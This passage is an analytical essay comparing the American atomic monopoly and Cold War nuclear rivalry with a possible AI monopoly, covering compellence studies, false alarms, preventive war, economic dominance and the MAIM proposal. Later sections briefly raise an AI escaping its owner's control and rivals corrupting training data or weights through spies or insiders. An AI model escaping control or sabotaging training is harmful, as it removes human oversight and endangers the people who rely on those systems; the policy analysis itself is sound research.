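| Threats against non-nuclear countries, with the same adjustments | 24% | 40% |

When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, 16% of threats succeeded, compared with 33% of all other threats. After adjustment, the overall difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers could be due to chance. There is therefore no sign in these figures that nuclear weapons help with compellence, and no good evidence that they make it harder.

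Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by pointing out that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city but cannot capture a province or rescue a hostage. The challenger's own survival is also rarely at stake, so its target doubts that it would accept the consequences of a nuclear attack. North Korea could have released the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship it seized in 1968, without harming its own security, and Iran could have released its American hostages in 1979, but both refused to give in to American threats. Nuclear challengers also did not push noticeably harder than others. They made a show of force in 78% of cases, compared with 74% for challengers without nuclear weapons.

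By contrast, Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, used a database of international crises and found that countries with a nuclear advantage were more likely to win. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, and argues that a country with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would expect to lose less in a war. Suppose each side values the prize at 10. A country that would lose 50 in a nuclear war can accept a 20% risk of one, because 20% of 50 is 10. A country that would lose 100 can accept only a 10% risk, so it should back down first.

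The two sides then attacked each other's data. Kroenig complained on the blog *Duck of Minerva* that some of his opponents' results implied that weak countries were better at coercion than strong ones, which he thought showed a fault in their list of threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied in their book that roughly 85% of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American planes carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, and the database counts the episode as an American victory and a Soviet defeat. Studies using such data also treat the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, although the United States had to fight after its threat failed.

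The criticism of Kroenig's data seems more damaging, because his database often measures something other than whether threats worked. A country can win a war after its threats have failed. His result also depends heavily on how researchers classify cases and which statistical model they choose. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, calls the finding "extremely unrobust" for this reason.

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal studied monopoly in crises more directly. They found in 2009 that a nuclear country was more likely to prevail over a non-nuclear one, and that the advantage faded when both had nuclear weapons. But they also used the crisis database, so their finding has the same problem. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that such studies disagree partly because crises follow different logics, which makes the results sensitive to the choice of cases.

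### Ten nuclear threats

Neither set of figures measures how well nuclear threats work, because most threats by nuclear powers don't involve nuclear weapons. When the United States threatened Haiti in 1994, nobody expected it to drop a nuclear bomb. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked for cases in which a country demanded some change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They found only ten since 1945.

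| Year | Threat by | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan must surrender | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain and France must leave the Suez Canal | They left, very likely for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | Western troops must leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Western troops must leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1962 | United States | The Soviet Union must remove its missiles from Cuba | Success |
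| 1969 | Soviet Union | China must return to border talks | Failure |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | The same, with a more explicit threat | Success |
| 1969 | United States | The Soviet Union and North Vietnam must help end the Vietnam War | Failure |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt must stop asking for American and Soviet troops | It did, very likely for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan must stop supporting terrorists | Failure |

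That makes three plausible successes out of ten. China and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons when they gave way, so Japan is the only success against a country without them. Japan is a very unusual case, because it was already losing the war and may have surrendered for other reasons. Sechser and Fuhrmann leave Japan out of their figures because they exclude demands made during a war.

Downes and Glaser think surprise made the atomic bomb more effective against Japan. Countries usually know about an opponent's nuclear weapons before a crisis starts, so those that fear the weapons can avoid the crisis. Japan had been at war for more than three years when it discovered that its enemy had an atomic bomb, so it could not have considered the bomb when deciding whether to fight. A monopoly may therefore give the most leverage when it first becomes known, and less once opponents have learned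 to plan around it.

### The disputes that never reach the record

These success rates could all be misleading because the disputes we know about are not a random sample, a problem social scientists call a selection effect. A country that fears a nuclear opponent may give way before anyone makes a threat, which leaves only the most stubborn countries to be threatened.

Suppose 100 countries each have a dispute with a challenger that has no nuclear weapons. Twenty-five give in before being threatened. The challenger threatens the other 75, and 24 of them give in, so its threats succeed 32% of the time. If the challenger had nuclear weapons, 60 countries might give in before being threatened, and eight of the remaining 40 might give in when threatened. Its threats would then succeed 20% of the time, the rate Sechser and Fuhrmann found for nuclear powers. But the nuclear challenger would get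 its way in 68 disputes, compared with 49 for the non-nuclear one.

A strong challenger may also demand more. If one country demands 90% of a disputed territory and another demands 30%, and each succeeds half the time, the first gains three times as much despite having the same success rate.

Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of selection, meaning that nuclear powers failed more often because they made threats only over the most important issues. If so, their demands should have concerned territory or leadership more often than other countries' demands, but they did so less often (51% compared with 72%). A statistical model that estimated both whether a country would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed gave much the same result as before.

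These tests are not conclusive, because they can adjust only for what the researchers measured. One objection in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, which reviews the book, is that countries choose whether to build nuclear weapons. Ambitious countries and those with dangerous neighbours are more likely to build them, and may also have harder disputes.

Downes and Glaser doubt that countries make many quiet concessions to a nuclear power before it threatens them. A country would hardly expect a nuclear threat over a minor issue, and a major concession would be easy to notice. It could also wait to see whether the threat came, since it could usually still give way afterwards. Their argument is convincing for dramatic concessions, such as handing over a province, but less so for demands that a weaker country never makes, or small favours it does to stay on good terms with a nuclear power. Stalin's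 decision not to press for an occupation zone in Japan, for example, would not appear in any list of American threats.

### Taboo or convenience

When an opponent cannot retaliate in kind, something other than fear of retaliation must explain why nuclear powers hold back. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as unacceptable, not merely unwise. The taboo grew slowly, helped by the anti-nuclear movement and diplomacy at the United Nations. In 1945 American leaders hardly debated whether to use the bomb. By the Vietnam War, and still more by the Gulf War of 1991, anyone who proposed using it had to overcome a strong presumption against it.

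Some of the best evidence for the nuclear taboo comes from people who disliked it. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained to the National Security Council that people put atomic weapons in a special category, and he wanted to break down this distinction, which he called false. He would have had no reason to fight the taboo if it had not existed, but his complaint also shows that a senior official could reject it while in office.

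The United States also had practical reasons for restraint. In Korea it had few good targets for atomic bombs and wanted to keep its stockpile for a war in Europe. In Vietnam its enemies often fought in small, scattered groups. A successful nuclear strike would have made other countries want a bomb, and an unsuccessful one would have made the American arsenal less frightening. As conventional weapons became more accurate, they could do more of the jobs that had once required a nuclear bomb.

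Moral and practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons are hard to separate because they usually applied together. Moral objections also strengthened the practical ones, since other countries would have punished a nuclear attack more severely if they thought it was wrong. A better test of moral restraint would be a war in which nuclear weapons were clearly useful, nobody could retaliate, and there was no good alternative. Public opinion gives some reason to worry that restraint would fail in such a war. In a 2015 survey about an imaginary war with Iran, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that most Americans approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

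### How rivalry multiplied the weapons

After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union built far more weapons than either needed to destroy the other's main cities. The American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. By then the world had more than 60,000, many of them hydrogen bombs much more powerful than the atomic bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Daniel Ellsberg, an American defence analyst, later wrote that in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected their war plan to kill up to 325 million people in the Soviet Union and China within six months.

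The United States and the Soviet Union could soon each be sure of striking back after an attack, a condition called mutual vulnerability, which ought to have made further building pointless. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne, 2017) finds from both governments' records that neither consistently accepted that it would remain vulnerable. Although the technical basis for a lasting balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, both countries kept looking for a way out by adding weapons or changing their plans for using them. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) describes how the United States agreed to limits on the number of weapons in the 1970s while spending heavily on more accurate missiles and on tracking Soviet submarines, both useful mainly for destroying Soviet weapons before they could be launched. Part of the arms race was an attempt by both countries to regain some of the safety of having no nuclear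 rival.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove them. American bombers and missiles went to the second-highest level of alert. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and another strayed over Siberia. American sailors also dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

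The crisis ended the next day, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He later estimated that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. The Americans had not known that the Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

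It is hard to say how much nuclear superiority contributed to the apparent American victory in the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had at least seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but its conventional forces around Cuba were also much stronger. Kennedy did not act as if nuclear superiority made him safe, and Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that he came out of the crisis convinced that superiority was not worth having. He also made concessions, which is why Downes and Glaser credit both countries with some success.

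Nuclear weapons can cause crises as well as restrain them. Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, points out that the Cuban missile crisis could not have happened in a world without them. He thinks the same may be true of the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, if the Soviet Union started them out of anger at American plans to give West German forces nuclear weapons. Anyone who credits nuclear rivalry with making leaders careful in these crises should also count the crises against it.

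### False alarms

Both countries built warning systems so they could respond before enemy missiles destroyed their own. These systems sometimes gave false alarms.

| Date | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1962 | A guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, which turned out to be a bear. A wrongly wired alarm in Wisconsin then sent pilots to take off in fighters with nuclear weapons | Somebody drove a car towards the planes and signalled them to stop |
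| 9 November 1979 | Data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a huge Soviet attack | Radars and satellites showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip made American screens show a changing number of missiles | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles | Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the Americans would attack with only five and reported a false alarm |
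| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on | The rocket flew away from Russia |

These mistakes might not have started a war even if the person involved had acted differently. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and 1983 was one of the tensest years of the Cold War. A monopolist would have much less reason to keep its forces ready to launch within minutes, because no enemy could destroy them with a nuclear attack.

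### Caution or luck

Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, thought that nuclear weapons had kept the peace and that their gradual spread to more countries might be good. He argued that before nuclear weapons, leaders often started wars because they could imagine winning without heavy losses, which is hard to imagine in a nuclear war. Even leaders who are unwise or unsure how many weapons the enemy has can be deterred, because a few weapons that survived an attack could destroy their main cities. Waltz wrote that "not much is required to deter", and he considered American estimates of how many weapons it took absurdly high.

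Scott Sagan answered that armies and bureaucracies control the weapons and do not always do what a sensible leader would want. They have their own interests, follow routines that do not suit the situation, and hide their mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he used American records to show how many things had gone wrong with nuclear forces, including the incident with the bear. Extra alarms and backup systems meant to reduce accidents also made the system more complicated and created new ways for it to fail. The two men debated in a 1995 book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

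Waltz could reply that none of the accidents led to war. People checked the warnings because they knew the consequences of a mistake. Fear of losing control may make leaders careful, and *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) suggests that war will probably remain unlikely where this fear endures. Sagan's evidence is compatible with this, since an organisation can be accident-prone while its leaders are very cautious. Waltz and Sagan mainly disagree about how much to infer from the absence of nuclear war.

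The historical record provides only limited evidence about the risk of nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the world would have had only a 13% chance of getting through forty years without one. At 1% a year, it would have had a 67% chance, and at 0.3% a year, an 89% chance. Forty years without nuclear war is therefore fairly good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.3%. The near misses suggest that the risk was not negligible, although they can also show that the safeguards worked.

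### Which was more dangerous?

The only wartime use of nuclear weapons, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, happened under a monopoly and killed more than 180,000 people by the end of 1945. The world came closest to a much larger nuclear war later, under rivalry. If such a war would have killed 300 million people, even a 0.06% chance of it over the whole Cold War would mean 180,000 expected deaths, about as many as the bombings caused. By this measure, rivalry was almost certainly more dangerous than the monopoly.

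The comparison changes if nuclear rivalry also prevented a conventional war. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. If rivalry removed a 50% chance of another war like it, it saved 35 million lives on average, which would balance a 12% chance of a nuclear war that killed 300 million. If the risk of nuclear war was 0.3% a year, it came to about 11% over forty years, and rivalry would have been just worth it. If the risk was 1% a year, it came to 33%, and the expected deaths would have been almost three times the lives saved. The historical record is consistent with either rate.

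These numbers are guesses, and they compare rivalry with a world in which nuclear weapons deterred nobody. A longer American monopoly might have prevented a third world war too, without exposing both sides to destruction. But it might have encouraged the United States to fight more small wars, or to threaten the Soviet Union once the Americans had enough bombs to win. No country has had thousands of hydrogen bombs and no nuclear rival, so nobody knows how such a country would behave.

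Later disputes between nuclear and non-nuclear countries don't fill this gap. The United States had a nuclear monopoly against China in 1950 and Iraq in 1990, but the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and the United States had to consider how it might respond, as Israel did in 1973. Even when no other nuclear power was likely to intervene, a nuclear attack would have set an example for countries that already had the bomb. August 1945 is the only time a country has used nuclear weapons in war, and the only time a nuclear power has fought a major war while no other country had them.

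## How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

The American atomic monopoly did little damage after 1945 partly because atomic bombs were a poor tool for ruling the world. They were slow to make, hard to deliver and no help in running a country. AI could be a much better tool, so American restraint may be a poor guide to how an AI monopolist would behave.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software with thousands of uses, that private companies develop it, and that no disaster like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can be useful even where it does not hold. For example, if a nuclear policy worked because inspectors could find uranium, there is reason to doubt it would work for software.

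### Seven features compared

The table's last two columns give a rough judgement of how each feature would make an AI monopoly differ from the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | AI | Danger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of inputs | Uranium turned out to be common | Few companies can make advanced chips | Similar | Longer at first |
| Copying and theft | Spies got notes and still needed factories | A thief gets the finished system | Greater | Shorter |
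| Speed of improvement | Slow until 1949 | Possibly very fast | Greater | Longer if the leader pulls away |
| Visibility to rivals | Aircraft could detect a test from far away | Data centres are visible, but abilities are not | Greater | Unclear |
| Usefulness short of war | Very little | Very great | Greater | Longer |
| Usefulness against citizens | Very little | Very great | Greater | Longer |
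| Escape from control | None | Possible | Greater | The owner might lose it to the AI |

Leslie Groves tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union and failed because there was plenty of it in the ground. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, so a country that controlled the supply could hold its rivals back for longer than Groves did. But Hatz points out that hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium because they are not radioactive.

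Developers also need fewer chips each year to get the same result. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) cites an estimate that better software doubles what a given amount of computing power can do about every six months. If that continued for four years, the length of the atomic monopoly, a system that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need only about 400 by the end. The leader would benefit from the same improvements and might stay ahead, but stopping others from reaching the level it had passed four years earlier would become harder and harder.

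Soviet spies learned how a plutonium bomb worked, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories to make one. Someone who copies an AI model's weights gets a working system and needs only the computers to run it, a risk that Hatz says has no direct nuclear parallel. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas about as fast as Los Alamos did. Miles Brundage, one of six experts who give their views in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), writes that the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their models.

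Theft would do less to end a monopoly if the leader's progress were speeding up. A contributor to the online discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that spies and leaks work at an ordinary human pace. If the leader were making progress 100 times as fast as normal, a model stolen a week ago would already be almost two years of normal progress behind. But a stolen model that could do AI research would speed up the thief's research too, if the thief had enough chips. Chips may therefore protect a monopoly better than secrecy.

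The average bomb in the American arsenal in 1949 was only a little more powerful than the one that destroyed Nagasaki. AI could change much faster once it does its own research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They note that even if overall progress were only ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into a year. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, which gave the United States time to work out what it was good for and the Soviet Union time to build its own bomb. An AI lead might become decisive before either side understood it.

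An AI monopoly would also be harder to detect than a nuclear one. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what the computers are doing, and a new model causes no explosion for aircraft to detect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that existing tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. Rivals could therefore fail to notice that a developer had gained a monopoly, or panic about one that did not exist.

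Nuclear powers have rarely gained much from their threats because few disputes are worth a nuclear strike. The owner of the best AI would have many more options, such as making money, improving its ordinary weapons or breaking into foreign computers. None of these has to kill anyone, so nothing like the nuclear taboo would hold the owner back. An AI monopoly could also pay for itself, unlike the atomic monopoly. Selling the technology might also help it spread, as Christiano expected, unless the owner sold only access and kept the weights.

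A government could use AI to find dissidents and replace disobedient officials, which it can't do with atomic bombs. Truman's bombs gave him no extra power over American voters. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their own country. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove.

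Bombs also don't act on their own. The Manhattan Project's closest equivalent to a loss of control was the fear that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that a risk of more than three in a million would be too high, and calculations put the real risk below that. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who feared losing a race might accept a risk of 10% or more, which would be over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

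### Could an AI lead defeat nuclear weapons?

Unlike the United States in 1945, an AI monopolist would face rivals that already had hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Whether its lead would be decisive depends heavily on whether AI could make those weapons useless.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could use cyberweapons or better drones to defeat its rivals in most disputes, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons, perhaps because its AI had found every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or had designed a missile defence that nothing could get through.

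The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power. An attacker would have to destroy that country's submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, independently of the others, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% each, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived.

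However, the chances might not be independent, because an AI that broke into the enemy's command system could disable every weapon at once. Fearon replies that countries can disconnect these systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. He also thinks such an attack would work only for a while, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

A perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. The enemy could add decoys, use missiles that change course at random, or deliver its warheads without missiles. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Some of these countermeasures would make the world more dangerous, even if they preserved deterrence.

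Most countermeasures take time, which is the main weakness in Fearon's case. If new submarines took five years to build, a country might not have that long. But an attacker would need time too. Even if AI could design new sensors and interceptors overnight, somebody would still have to build them, train people to use them and persuade a large organisation to change its habits. A rapid advance in software would help an attacker most if the attack required only software.

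Rendall and colleagues object that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that humans asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They are right that Fearon's list of countermeasures covers only attacks that people can think of. But Fearon has a good answer. If AI could do anything, it would make no sense to race for it, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy would be to stop everyone from building it. If AI couldn't defeat nuclear weapons, a country would have much less to gain from winning the race and much less to fear from losing it.

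Even if Fearon is right, nuclear deterrence would protect only some people from an AI monopolist. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Most others would have to rely on an ally, and Fearon accepts that better AI could help an army seize territory that a nuclear power didn't consider vital. For example, he says better targeting could help China attack Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also wouldn't protect the monopolist's own citizens from it.

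### Could a lead grow into economic dominance?

A lead might also become permanent without any attack. Sytsma, of the American research organisation RAND, calls this a decisive economic advantage. He models a leading economy and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Copying and competition usually shrink these gaps. But a lead in one area can also widen the others, because better AI is worth using more widely, wider use provides data that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

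A stripped-down version with only two gaps shows how this can turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Let *x* be the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use. Each shrinks at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, but each also feeds the other with strength *b*:

change in *x* per year = −0.2*x* + *bz*

change in *z* per year = −0.2*z* + *bx*

If the two gaps start equal, both change at a rate of *b* − 0.2. They halve in about seven years when *b* is 0.1 and double in about seven years when *b* is 0.3. The same initial lead can therefore disappear if *b* is below 0.2 or grow without limit if *b* is above 0.2.

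Sytsma's full model behaves similarly. He ran thousands of simulations in which the leader had an advantage for three months to two years. In some, the follower caught up, and in others, a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen even if AI didn't improve itself. In one example, AI is no more productive than a human worker and every advantage fades quickly by itself, but AI improves so much through use that the leader still pulls away. A shortage of chips may not help the follower, because the leader can use its extra income to buy more of them.

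These results show that economic dominance is possible, but not how likely it is. Nobody has measured how strongly using advanced AI speeds up further improvements in AI, so Sytsma tried strengths from none to very strong. He also assumed that AI could replace any human worker and would stay under control. History gives some reason to expect followers to catch up. Britain lost its lead in machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors, as a newsletter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out. The article adds that a follower could match the leader's models and still fall behind economically.

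Fearon doubts that even enormous wealth would let a country conquer a nuclear power. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous for much larger powers. A very rich AI monopolist might therefore have to tolerate a poor, hostile North Korea forever. The monopolist could still buy most of the world's chips, hire the best researchers and make other countries depend on its services, which would be enough to preserve its monopoly.

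Sytsma found that a follower has a much better chance of stopping the leader while the gap between them is small. This might encourage the follower to invest early, but also to attack early.

### The Manhattan Trap

During the American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s, some Americans talked about preventive war. With AI, the country that is behind may have the stronger motive for such a war, because it could stop the monopoly from forming. In 1945 the Soviet Union was an ally of the United States and had no means of bombing Los Alamos. China could attack American data centres, and its nuclear weapons would make the United States think carefully before retaliating.

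Katzke and Futerman use this possibility to argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons against one. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China will understand it too, and will see an American project as a threat to its survival. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up fighting the leader.

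They can think of only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely, because so large a project would use a lot of electricity, equipment and people.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be very close, and neither country could spare any time for safety.

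If Chinese spies could steal the project's results, China would keep up and the United States would gain no lasting advantage. Better security could prevent the theft, but it would give China more reason to use force.

Even if the American project avoided war, it might lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI could gain a decisive advantage over every army and every other AI only if it improved extremely quickly, which is when it would be hardest to control. If the project kept control, Americans would then have to worry about whoever was in charge of it. If the project had an 80% chance of getting past each of these three dangers in turn, it would have only a 51% chance of getting past all three.

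Whether both countries should hold back depends on what each wants most and how much it trusts the other. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one in nine.

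Cooperation looks easy here only because winning the race alone is worth so little. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the race would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Researchers at RAND have modelled the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma. The two models differ mainly in how much a country could gain by winning alone, which depends on whether it could keep control of its AI and avoid a war.

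Rendall and colleagues agree that a race could lead to war, but give several reasons it might not. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, or doubt that they could destroy a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop people from writing software. But Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A race could make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous even if nobody planned to start a war over AI.

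### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could prevent a monopoly without causing a war. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which an attack by either side would destroy both. If one state tried to gain a monopoly, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether the state kept control of its AI or lost it. Since every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

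A rival would begin by spying on the project. Its hackers, or employees it had bribed or blackmailed, could then quietly corrupt the training data or the weights so that the finished model performed poorly. If that wasn't enough, the rival could openly attack the project's power supply or cooling systems, then bomb its data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Putting a data centre underground would give it some protection, though hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

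The proposal includes several ways to keep a small act of sabotage from growing into a war. States would make clear in advance what they would attack and how, and build data centres far from cities. They would let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These inspectors might be AI systems that reveal only whether a site is following the rules. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

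A country threatens nuclear retaliation against an attack that everyone would notice, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it would have to sabotage a rival's project before the project succeeded, based on a guess about what it might become. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of being close to dominance in any given year. If it is close, spies raise the alarm 90% of the time, and if it isn't, they raise a false alarm 10% of the time. Only about a third of all alarms would then be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a project that wasn't close to dominance.

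The saboteur would also find it hard to do the right amount of damage, since too little would leave the project on course and too much might start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which would help to hide an attack. But that unpredictability would also make it hard for the saboteur to know whether the attack had worked. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a programme at all.

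Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that secret sabotage is hard to deter by threatening revenge, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Small attacks might therefore become common. He also thinks China might prefer to let the United States make the expensive breakthroughs and then copy them. In that case theft would do more to prevent a monopoly than the threat of sabotage would.

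A different approach would be to make such attacks useless by making the AI industry more resilient, as *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends. The paper draws on the nuclear rivalry, which became more stable once each side's weapons could survive a surprise attack, because there was less to gain from striking first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Resilience looks safer if the main danger is an attack on a project that was never going to dominate anyone, but vulnerability looks safer if the main danger is that one country will gain a monopoly, or lose control of its AI while trying.

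If MAIM worked, competition would be much less of a race, since nobody could expect to win. It might also delay superintelligence and give people more time to make it safe. But it would need at least two states that could spy on and sabotage each other, and a country with much better AI might be able to protect itself while attacking its rivals. MAIM would therefore be least reliable when it was most needed, when one country was close to a monopoly.

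### Would it be safer to go faster?

Sarah Kreps disagrees that speed is the problem. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. They may mistake a defensive project for an offensive one, or strike because they think they are about to fall behind. Kreps points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were very uncertain about each other. A quicker transition would shorten this dangerous period. Once AGI arrived, it might make wars less likely by helping leaders predict how their rivals would react to a threat or a blockade.

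Her argument assumes that governments can follow each other's progress reasonably well, for example through published tests and developers' use of computing power. A race would make this less likely, because each side would have more to hide. Brundage also argues that competition is already making companies cut corners. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but external testing now often lasts only days or weeks. Faster releases could therefore make it clearer who is ahead but less clear whether anyone's AI is safe.

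Better information did not always calm the nuclear rivalry. By the autumn of 1961 the American government knew that it had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, and one of its officials said so in public. Soviet humiliation at having this weakness exposed may have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Abbink and colleagues likewise found that players attacked each other less when they couldn't see who had more rockets. Clearer information would help most if it showed that neither side was close to winning, but it could make an attack more tempting if it showed that one side was.

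### Racing against a rival that isn't racing

Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for war and peace than what it can do. A country might attack because it wrongly thought its enemy was about to escape nuclear deterrence, even if Fearon is right that no country can do so. It might also start a race against a rival that wasn't racing, as the United States did at least twice with nuclear weapons.

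Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. President Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, but by the following June the German government had decided not to make a similar effort. It expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The United States went on to spend up to 0.4% of its annual national income on the project, and tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

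The second mistake was the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that it could have several hundred such missiles sometime between 1959 and 1961. Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues at RAND thought these missiles might destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks during his first summer there and didn't join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it. Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages, but he was bluffing. In 1961 a new estimate found that it had four long-range missiles, compared with about forty American ones.

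The Soviet Union made a similar mistake in the 1970s. It built the largest biological weapons programme in history partly because it thought the Americans were secretly doing the same, but President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

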